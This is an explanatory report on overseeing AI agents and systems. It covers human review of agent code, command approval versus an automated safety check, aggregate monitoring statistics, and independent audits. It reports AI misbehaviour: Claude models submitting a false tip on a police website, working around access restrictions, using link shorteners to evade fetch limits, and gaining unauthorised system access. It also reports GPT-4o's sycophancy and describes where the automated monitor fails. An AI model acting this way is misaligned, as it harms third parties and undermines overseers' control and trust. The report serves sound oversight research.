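*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people check an agent's finished work. The 36 participants, who had at least basic programming skills, were each given six short tasks, and a coding agent wrote a function for each task. Two of the six solutions were correct, two had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and two had a silent defect that broke one of the requirements but did not make the tests fail. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

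Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond running the supplied tests, but they often chose the wrong check. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 23 cases participants made only general checks, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. In 35 they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they did not realise what it meant.

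Participants who rated themselves advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, while beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, though not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is only weak evidence. Learning about their own misses may have helped more. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and their success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, while their confidence hardly changed. Practice may explain part of the gain.

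The 39% is not a general catch rate, because the tasks were short, the researchers had planted the defects, and success ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. The finding about confidence matters more for anyone who organises reviews, because asking reviewers whether they are sure is a poor way to find out whether they have checked the right things.

### Approving commands one at a time

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic then switched its individual and team plans to "auto mode", in which an AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks those it judges dangerous. The article announcing the change includes a test of whether people stop an agent's dangerous action, the largest such test described so far in this report.

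A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

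The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the check would have allowed, or about 5%. Adding the testers as a second barrier behind the check would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed the same. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic does not report whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point, so the testers who got through many requests may have been less careful to begin with. Even the early rate is low, so reducing the number of requests would not by itself make these testers good reviewers.

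In real use, people rejected 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented to them. Anthropic takes the first figure as a sign that many users click without reading. That is plausible, but most requests are harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. Someone who rejects a plan may also just prefer a different approach. Like the override rate, these figures do not measure how many dangerous proposals people caught. They do suggest that people engage more with a plan, which sets out a goal and a method they can disagree with, than with each command in a long series.

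According to the same article, 62% of users had at some point turned off approval requests or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all requests switched off. Requiring a person to approve every action may therefore produce less review than it appears to.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded each one for serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so those in auto mode may have been doing safer work. The percentages also depend on what caused the safety systems to flag a session in each mode.

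Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers accept auto mode. It says that adopting auto mode is associated with about 25% more completed code changes among business customers. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, and an engineer whose own database is at risk would probably check more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but they are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% figure to an expert examining one important change.

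### How the automated check works, and what it misses

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the check. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, skip the check, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo. For most other actions, an AI model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands and decides whether to allow the next one. The designers withheld the agent's explanations from this model to keep the agent from talking it into a bad decision.

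The check has a fast first stage that blocks anything suspicious and a slower second stage that reconsiders what the first has blocked. If the block stands, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to ask the user.

When Anthropic tested this version on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

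In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent overwrites the shared history of the code. A model can't easily infer whether the user meant to allow that, but the user could answer in seconds. This is the best argument in these data for asking a person. It applies only if the person reads the request, and the testers' results show how easily people can fail to do so.

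### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled in a form there, indicating that it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam.

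Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the event, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Two days later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behaviour. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and had submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It had also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies, described the real-world impact as minimal, and suspended live internet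 access for all its internal evaluations.

Anthropic's search for earlier and more serious incidents helps explain why detection can take so long. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 run records and found three incidents. The search missed a set of records containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across those records in August while preparing material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case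 as serious.

So a complete record can go unread for seven months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a faster response that the company introduced after the security incidents. An automated check looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Approving a plan would have helped little in the Philadelphia case, because the assignment was to make up tasks on arbitrary pages. The harm came from one recognisable action, submitting a form on a real police website. In a separate case that Anderson reports, the model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. A technical block on submission would not have relied on the model to stop itself.

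### Which actions should people approve?

There is a strong case for using automated checks on routine actions. No insurer could have people meaningfully examine 10 million actions a year, while automated checks keep pace with the agent and do not tire. In Anthropic's study, the automated check stopped more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did.

The case for human review is stronger when an action is irreversible or high-stakes. An automated check that misses one dangerous command in ten may be acceptable when the result is a broken test file, but not when it is a deleted customer database. The user may also know things that are not available to the check, including what they meant. If the agent and the check use similar models, they may miss the same problems. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

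Yet a final approval button is weak protection if people treat it like every other approval request. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers have designed agents around the agents' needs and left overseers with too much material and too many requests. They also warn that people who rely on agents for long periods lose the skills to oversee them. They want developers to build in deliberate pauses and displays that help people regain an overview, and employers to rotate staff and train them to recognise fatigue. Their position paper draws on earlier research and does not test these remedies on agents.

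A sensible arrangement for the insurer would first remove powers the agent does not need. If it cannot delete claim files, nobody has to approve deletions. An automated check would examine the remaining actions, and people would approve only the few that are costly or hard to reverse, such as large payments and refusals on suspicion of fraud. If there were 50,000 of these a year, the ten reviewers would have almost 16 minutes for each. They could see what the customer asked for, what the agent has done so far and what would happen next. The insurer could measure their catch rate by planting dangerous requests, as it did with wrong decisions.

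The case for this division of labour is a judgement based on indirect evidence. Anthropic tested people on a stream of routine requests, and neither its study nor the interviews show how many dangerous actions people catch when they see only a few important requests and have time to examine them.

The insurer would also have to define "important" in advance, and an agent can exceed a limit in small steps. If people must approve every payment above €10,000, an agent can pay a garage €30,000 in four instalments of €7,500 without triggering a review. Someone would have to add up the payments to notice the problem.

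## What can be seen only across many outputs?

Many problems, like the agent's payments to the garage, are visible only when outputs are examined together, such as a high error rate, a gap between two groups of customers, or a slow decline over several months. Aggregate monitoring is used to find these problems, because a reviewer could read a thousand files carefully and still not know whether the system had got worse over time.

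An organisation that monitors an AI system typically logs what the system does, decides what to measure, and establishes what is normal. Its staff then check a sample of outputs against the right answers and compare the results over time and between groups. When a figure crosses a limit, they investigate.

### What organisations monitor

The table lists the six categories of monitoring in the NIST study by Rao and colleagues, with an example of each from the invented insurer.

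| Category | What people measure | What the insurer might track |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The share of claims it decides wrongly |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives a steady service | How often the document reader crashes |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, and whether outputs are clear and good | Whether customers understand their refusal letters |
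| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse | Invoices forged to get past the software |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and guidelines | Whether each letter contains the explanations the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Whether late payments slow a flooded town's recovery |

The researchers drafted the categories from an initial set of 23 papers, with suggestions from three language models. In April and May 2025 they held workshops with 33 experts from US federal agencies, 26 from outside government, and 157 participants in a NIST consortium. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements by topic. Compared with the published papers, the workshop discussions focused more on human factors and less on security. These counts measure what specialists discuss, which may differ from what most often goes wrong.

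Practitioners described five obstacles that affect every category: a lack of trusted methods and standards, poor visibility, the pace of change, weak incentives, and limited money and expertise. A company that builds on someone else's model can't inspect the model's training data, and the developer often doesn't know what the company does with the outputs. Incentives are weak partly because customers may not want to pay for monitoring. A more basic difficulty, raised by one participant, is that it is often unclear "what exactly to monitor and how".

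### Logs, measures and right answers

A useful log for the insurer would contain the documents the system received, its decision, the version of the model and its instructions, any change a reviewer made, and what happened to the claim afterwards. Without the version, analysts can't connect a rise in errors to a software update. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logs as a barrier, since different machines or companies may run different parts of one system. If the insurer's document reader and payment software use different claim numbers, nobody can trace an underpayment to a misread bill.

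Counting successful appeals is the cheapest way to measure errors, but it makes the error rate look too low and can hide a gap between groups. Suppose that when the insurer wrongly decides a claim, 10% of majority customers appeal and win, but only 3% of minority customers do, perhaps because the appeal form comes in one language. The insurer then counts 850 errors in 475,000 majority claims and 45 in 25,000 minority claims. Both rates come to 0.18%, but the real rates are 1.8% and 6%. The count understates errors tenfold for the majority group and more than thirtyfold for the minority group.

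To measure errors directly, people have to label a sample of claims with the right decision. They should work from the original documents without seeing what the system decided, because otherwise automation bias will affect the labels too. They will still make mistakes. If they wrongly mark 1% of the system's correct decisions as errors, a true error rate of 2% will look like almost 3%.

Having two people label each claim helps, although specialists may disagree about the hard ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who judged the chatbot's replies on subjects such as suicide agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. When specialists disagree this often, a small change in the measured rate may reflect who did the labelling.

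### How many claims does the insurer have to check?

A sample rarely has exactly the same error rate as the whole. The standard error gives the typical size of this chance difference. For a rate *p* measured on *n* cases, it is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

In large samples, the measured rate falls within two standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time. If the insurer labels 1,000 claims picked at random, the standard error of its overall error rate is 0.44 percentage points, so the measured rate will probably fall between 1.1% and 2.9%. That is precise enough for many purposes, but not for comparing the two groups, because only about 50 of the 1,000 claims come from the minority.

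| Sample | Group | Claims checked | Wrong decisions expected | Standard error of the group's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | Minority | 50 | 3 | 3.4 points |
| 1,000 at random | Everyone else | 950 | 17 | 0.4 points |
| 1,000 from each group | Minority | 1,000 | 60 | 0.75 points |
| 1,000 from each group | Everyone else | 1,000 | 18 | 0.42 points |

The gap between the groups is 4.2 points, but its standard error in the random sample is 3.4 points, so a difference of this size could easily arise by chance even if the system treated everyone alike. The gap may also fail to show up, because in about one random sample in five, the 50 minority claims would include no more than one wrong decision.

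With 1,000 claims from each group, the standard error of the gap falls to 0.86 points. The gap is almost five times that, so chance is no longer a plausible explanation. To get as many minority claims from a simple random sample, the insurer would have to label 20,000 claims instead of 2,000.

Analysts who sample this way must reweight the results to estimate the overall error rate. The 2,000 claims would contain about 78 wrong decisions, or 3.9%, but half of the sample comes from a group that files 5% of all claims. Weighting each group by its real share gives 0.05 × 6% + 0.95 × 1.8%, or about 2%.

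If deciding each claim again takes half an hour, the job needs 1,000 hours, less than 8% of the time the insurer's ten reviewers work in a year. The insurer must also have thought of comparing this group with the rest. Comparing every group it can think of can produce false positives. An analyst who compares 100 groups that the system treats identically should expect about five to show a "significant" difference at the usual 5% level.

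A system may still fail many times a year even if a sample of its outputs contains no failures. Suppose the insurer checks 1,000 claims for one serious fault, paying the wrong person, and finds no case. If the true rate were *p*, the probability of this result would be (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. The sample is therefore compatible with rates up to 0.3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*. For the insurer, 0.3% would mean 1,500 payments a year to the wrong person. To bring the limit down to 50 a year, its staff would have to check 30,000 claims and find no case.

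### Baselines and drift

The insurer can detect changes by comparing the system's current performance with that of its first weeks, but this won't reveal a problem that was there from the start. If the system has decided 6% of the minority group's claims wrongly since its first day, the error rate stays flat and no alarm goes off. The insurer also needs a comparison that doesn't depend on the system's history, such as with the error rate for the majority group or that of the claims handlers the system replaced.

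Drift can take several forms, which need different methods of detection. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, distinguish three. They write about medical systems that diagnose or predict, and leave out language models, but their distinctions fit the insurer too:

- Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, while the right answer for any given input stays the same. The switch from scans to phone photographs is an example.
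- Label shift is a change in the mix of right answers. Flu cases rise in winter, and after a hailstorm a larger share of claims for dented cars is genuine.
- Concept drift is a change in the right answer for the same input. A court declares an exclusion clause invalid, and the insurer has to pay claims in June that it could properly refuse in May.

Analysts can detect the switch to photographs by comparing the files that arrived in two periods, without knowing which decisions are right. The court ruling doesn't change how the claims look, so analysts need freshly labelled claims to see its effect. Dolin and colleagues note that labels often come late, cost a lot or don't exist.

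A change in the data may do no harm, so the paper proposes a second test for whether performance has actually fallen. If *M*₀ is the system's performance before release and *M*₁ its performance now, the organisation raises the alarm only when it has good statistical evidence that

*M*₀ − *M*₁ > τ

where τ is the largest loss it is prepared to accept. An insurer that starts at 98% accuracy and sets τ at half a point would tolerate a fall to 97.5%. After an alarm, analysts look for the patients or customers who account for the decline, since a stable average can conceal a deterioration in one group.

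Dolin and colleagues argue for this approach but do not test it in a hospital. They say that clinicians currently check performance by hand and sporadically, and they cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

### Where to set the alarm

Any alarm limit trades false alarms against slow detection. Suppose the insurer labels 1,000 random claims each month, and its normal error rate is 2%. If it investigates whenever it finds 29 or more errors, it will have a false alarm about once every two and a half years. If the true rate rises to 3%, which means about 5,000 more wrong decisions a year, each month's sample has a 60% chance of triggering an alarm.

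If the insurer sets its alarm threshold at 34 errors, false alarms will be decades apart, but it will have only about a one-in-four chance each month of noticing the same rise, and will take almost four months on average to do so. Larger samples would reduce both false alarms and delays, but 12,000 labels a year already take 6,000 hours, nearly half of the reviewers' time.

Tracking more measures also produces more false alarms. An insurer that tracked 40 figures, using the stricter limit of 29 for each, would have more than one false alarm a month. Staff who investigate a false alarm every few weeks may start to ignore alarms. Dolin and colleagues point to statistical procedures that control the share of false alarms across many measures.

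AI companies that look for dangerous conversations have a much harder problem because these conversations are so rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages, or 100 in a million, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

Suppose that 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and that a detector finds 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the rest. It correctly flags 90 conversations and wrongly flags about 5,000 harmless ones. Only 90 of about 5,090 flags are right, or 1.8%, so staff who banned every flagged user would almost always be wrong. A second, more careful check of the flagged conversations is practical, but it cannot recover the ten harmful ones that the detector missed.

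Counting flags is a poor way to estimate how common the harm is, because it would give a rate of 0.5%, about fifty times too high. Analysts can subtract the expected false flags, but they need to know that number very precisely. If the detector wrongly flags 0.51% of harmless conversations instead of 0.50%, it produces 100 extra flags, as many as there are harmful conversations in total. OpenAI therefore warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. It also tests its models on conversations selected to provoke bad answers. These produce enough failures to compare two versions of a model, but the failure rates are a weak guide to how often a model fails in ordinary use.

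When an alarm goes off, investigators should first check the measurement itself, because a new form or a different team of labellers can make performance appear to decline. Analysts then break the errors down by date, software version, document type and customer group. Finally, somebody has to open individual files. A chart can show that errors rose in March on claims from one region, but a claims handler has to look at a bill to discover that the system drops zeros.

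### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic (too eager to please). According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

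OpenAI had tested the update on prepared questions and then with a small number of real users, comparing their reactions with those of people who had the existing version. The results of both tests looked good. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured it. Managers gave the favourable figures more weight than the impressions of a few testers and released the update.

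The user test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use, which can favour agreeable answers because people often like being agreed with. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to train the update, so it had trained the model partly towards the kind of approval that the test then counted as success. Participants in the NIST workshops raised this danger as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. OpenAI's early explanation was broader, suggesting that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may together have made the model too agreeable.

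Monitoring after release worked better. OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday its staff had concluded from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's serious mistake was to give measures of approval more weight than the testers' doubts about a quality that nobody had measured. It has since said it will block a release over behaviour problems even when the figures look good.

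An insurer could make the same mistake by relying on customer satisfaction. Customers whom the system overpays are likely to be very satisfied.

### Anthropic's degraded responses

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a failure that took longer to find. On 5 August 2025, a fault began sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. Later that month, engineers introduced two more faults. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other sometimes made a model discard the most probable next word. On 29 August, a routine change to how traffic was distributed made the first fault far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

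Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the normal variation in feedback and did not investigate until late in the month. It began deploying a fix for the misrouted requests on 4 September, 30 days after the fault appeared.

The fault was hard to detect partly because it affected so few requests. Even if every misrouted request had produced a useless answer, the overall failure rate would have risen by at most 0.8 percentage points in the first weeks, which is less than two standard errors in the insurer's monthly sample of 1,000. But a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to get the same server for the next question, so some people had repeated trouble while others had none. An average over all requests hides this, just as the insurer's overall 2% hides the minority group's 6%.

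Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, in part because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Internal privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to the bad conversations, especially those users had not submitted as feedback. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints seem contradictory. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

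A similar failure followed in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes in the company's coding agent. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, on 26 March it introduced a fault that made the agent forget its earlier reasoning, and on 16 April it instructed the model to write less. Staff began looking into complaints in early March, but at first neither their own use of the agent nor their evaluations reproduced the problems. An internal experiment helped hide the forgetting fault. The instruction to write less had passed weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of evaluations revealed a 3% drop on one of them.

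Both accounts come from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check how complete they are. Their evidence that users twice noticed a decline before the company's measurements showed it is credible, though, because it is unflattering to Anthropic. Complaints are too noisy to replace measurement, but a rise in them is a good reason to doubt measurements that show no decline.

### Privacy against detail

The privacy rules that slowed Anthropic's engineers exist because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and few would want an employee to read this. But a company that never looks at conversations cannot know how people use or misuse its model. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes Anthropic's attempt to study conversations in bulk without having people read them.

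An AI model reads each conversation and writes a short answer to a question about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Software then groups similar answers into clusters. Another model gives each cluster a title and a summary, and the system arranges the clusters in a hierarchy from broad subjects to narrow ones. An analyst sees the clusters' titles, summaries and sizes, but not the conversations.

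Four safeguards protect users' privacy. The first model leaves private details out of its answers. The system discards clusters that contain too few conversations or accounts. The model that summarises the clusters is also instructed to omit private details, and a final check removes any cluster that still contains them. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the clusters that reached analysts.

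In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known subjects, Clio assigned 94% to the right categories, against 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are messier, so its accuracy on them is probably lower.

Anthropic has used Clio to find abuse that reviewers could not have recognised from single conversations. Many accounts were being used to ask Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the cluster was suspiciously large. Staff investigated, found a coordinated network and removed it. Anthropic also used Clio to check its other detectors. They had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and for statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and had often missed sexually explicit text when the user asked for a translation.

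Each safeguard removes some detail. If a cluster must contain at least 50 people, a problem that affects 40 does not show up. If the insurer's system rejects one clinic's invoices, the dozen patients affected would probably never appear in such an analysis. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot be used to find a single case of extreme misuse or to prove that a problem is absent. Anthropic therefore keeps more privacy protection for research than for safety investigations, where it drops the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results to individual accounts.

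In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies with Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Each received summaries of about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that a badly worded question can put conversations into the wrong categories, and that the error is hard to catch because the privacy rules prevent anyone from reading the conversations. The groups first tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but people use Claude differently from the way those chats suggest, and some questions that had worked in the tests gave misleading results.

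The errors may be biased in one direction. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), a model that must name a problem in every conversation will name one, however trivial, so the results overstate how often things go wrong. The remedy is to let the model answer that nothing notable happened.

Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published results and failed, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, which will hide more small problems. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered private details from up to 65% of artificial medical chats in a local copy of the system, though Anthropic considers such an attack impractical against the deployed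 system.

### Harm that never reaches the log

Some outcomes become known years later, and others never do. The decisions that lack an outcome are often refusals, which are also the most likely to have hurt someone. Labelling a random sample helps when the documents contain the answer, but it cannot show an employer how the applicants it rejected would have performed.

Other harm does not appear in the records that reviewers can examine. A customer who gives up on an impossible online form leaves no decision for analysts to sample. Tamkin and colleagues point out that conversations do not show what people did afterwards, so a log of medical advice does not record who followed it. Employees may use AI tools through personal accounts that their employer cannot see. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download has no central log of its use. Asking users about their experience fills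 some of these gaps, but participants in the NIST workshops warned that people ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Public incident databases fill some of the remaining gaps.

A model might also behave well only when it detects monitoring, a difficulty Rao and colleagues list under security. For most systems this is a smaller worry than missing labels. But if it happened, it would undermine sampling's assumption that the cases people check resemble those they don't.

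### The duty to monitor in EU law

The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. *Article 72*, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, requires them to collect, document and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, they must also examine how it interacts with other AI systems. They must include a monitoring plan in the system's technical documentation, and the monitoring should be proportionate to the risks. Separate duties cover the reporting of serious incidents.

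Developers will depend on their customers for much of this. A company that sells claims software, for example, does not see the appeals, complaints and corrected payments, which the insurer holds. The article allows developers to use data from deployers but does not itself oblige deployers to provide any. It also excludes the sensitive operational data of police and other law-enforcement authorities.

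The article also sets no sample size, alarm limit or list of groups to compare, though these choices determine whether monitoring finds anything. The Commission may address some of them in its guidance and template for monitoring plans, which it has to adopt by 2 September 2027, three months before the postponed duties for systems in the Annex III areas begin. Until then, a developer could count successful appeals, report an error rate of 0.18% for every group, and have a monitoring plan that looks complete.

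## What can an independent audit establish?

An outsider who reassessed a sample of the insurer's claims would soon discover that its reported error rate of 0.18% is wrong. The insurer's own analysts could do the same work, but they may have reasons to avoid it, and customers and regulators may have reason to doubt their findings. An independent audit is meant to give people outside an organisation a conclusion they can rely on. How far they can rely on it depends mainly on what the auditor could see and who paid for the work.

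### From scope to follow-up

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes a procedure based on financial auditing. It draws on the authors' experience at BABL AI, a firm that audits hiring software under a New York City law.

The auditor first sets the scope, which is the system, period and risks the audit covers. The next step is to choose criteria that an auditor can check with a definite result. For example, "The system is fair" is too vague, but "No group's error rate is more than one percentage point above another's" would work if the criteria also include a method for measuring errors.

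Once the criteria are settled, the auditor needs access to the system and evidence about it. The auditor can either test the system, which is called direct assessment, or examine how well the company tested it, which is called indirect verification. Direct assessment protects better against rubber-stamping. Lam and colleagues still base their procedure on verification, partly because it is more efficient when a company has its own audit team, and partly because auditors who run the tests themselves may be unable to judge them impartially. The risk at the insurer is that a neatly documented count of successful appeals could pass if the auditor checked only that staff had counted correctly.

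The auditor then compares the evidence with the criteria and reaches a finding, such as pass or fail. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out how this should work for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Auditors would specify their tests and measures of success before seeing any results, so that nobody can pick a flattering measure afterwards. They would let the company correct factual errors in a draft and would record its objections. The final report would state the audit's scope, any exclusions and the reasons for them, how confident the auditor is, and the reasoning behind each conclusion. The company's board and sometimes a regulator would receive the full report, and the public would receive a summary.

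Follow-up comes last, when someone checks whether the company has fixed what the auditor found. The auditor usually cannot force it to.

### Behaviour, procedures and claims

An audit can examine a system's behaviour, an organisation's procedures, or the truth of the organisation's public claims. Suppose the insurer's monitoring plan requires analysts to count successful appeals every month, and the insurer assures customers that its system makes errors in 0.18% of cases in every group. Auditors checking the procedures would find that the analysts followed the plan. Auditors checking the system's behaviour by reassessing 1,000 claims from each group would find about 60 wrong decisions in the minority sample and 18 in the other. This would also show that the public claim is false, because at an error rate of 0.18% each sample should contain about two wrong decisions.

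A favourable audit of a company's procedures is weak evidence about how its AI system behaves unless the procedures are good. Testing the system's behaviour reveals errors in the cases tested, but not why the company failed to notice them or whether it would notice the next time.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to consider the whole company, because an accurate finding about one part can mislead about the rest. For example, a developer may submit its flagship product for audit while its staff use less restricted internal versions. It may protect its public service well but leave the model itself exposed to theft. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still carry them out as part of an agent. At the insurer, an auditor who tested only the software would overlook the ten reviewers, who may correct some of its errors and add others.

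### Insiders, contractors and uninvited outsiders

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, classify auditors by their relationship to the organisation being audited. Internal auditors belong to it, and external auditors work for it under a contract. Third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and non-profit groups, have no contract with it. Many writers also call hired outsiders "third parties".

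Internal auditors know the systems and can access records quickly, but their employer decides their pay and promotion. Brundage and colleagues consider them too dependent on that employer to reassure outsiders on their own. Contracted auditors can see confidential material without being employees, but wanting the client to hire them again may compromise their independence.

Uninvited auditors can ask questions that the company would rather avoid and publish the answers. They usually have to rely on evidence they can collect from outside. For example, a patients' association might compare refusal letters from one clinic. Lam and colleagues would not call such work an audit, because the investigators have no formal access to the system, but they accept that it can uncover real flaws.

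### What access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four main kinds of access. The last column applies them to the insurer.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it allows | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's outputs for inputs the auditor chooses | Tests on prepared cases and attempts to provoke failures | Submitting invented claims |
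| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of different outputs | A more efficient search for failures | Seeing how close a refused claim came to approval |
| White-box | The whole model, including its internal calculations, and the ability to train it further | Stronger attacks, study of how the model reaches an answer, and a search for hidden abilities | Checking whether the model infers a customer's group |
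| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, details of deployment and internal test results | Tracing a fault to its cause and judging the developer's decisions | Finding that one type of bill causes many errors |

Black-box tests can mislead because the result depends on which inputs the auditor thinks of. Suppose the insurer's auditor writes 500 pairs of claims that are identical except for the customer's name and address, and the system decides both claims in every pair alike. This is good evidence that it does not respond to names. But the minority group's high error rate may occur because the software misreads the layout of bills from local garages. If none of the invented claims uses that layout, the test will miss the pattern, which would be visible in the logs of real claims.

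A company that knows the test cases can also adjust the outputs for them without fixing the underlying fault. Even if it doesn't, a limited number of queries cannot prove that a failure never occurs. Casper and colleagues illustrate the advantage of deeper access with a chatbot that might pander to users' political views. With black-box access, an auditor can only collect examples of its answers, while white-box access lets the auditor check whether the model's internal calculations contain any trace of the user's politics. If they don't, there is stronger reason to believe that the model will not pander in this way, although the techniques for reading a model's internals are still imperfect.

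Cen and Alur defend black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should have. It produces direct evidence of what the system does, works for any type of model, and takes few enough resources to repeat often. They accept that it cannot reveal what developers intended or whether developers followed good practice. They therefore disagree with Casper and colleagues less than the title of the latter's paper suggests. Both teams consider queries insufficient for some audits, but Casper and colleagues would require deeper access much more often.

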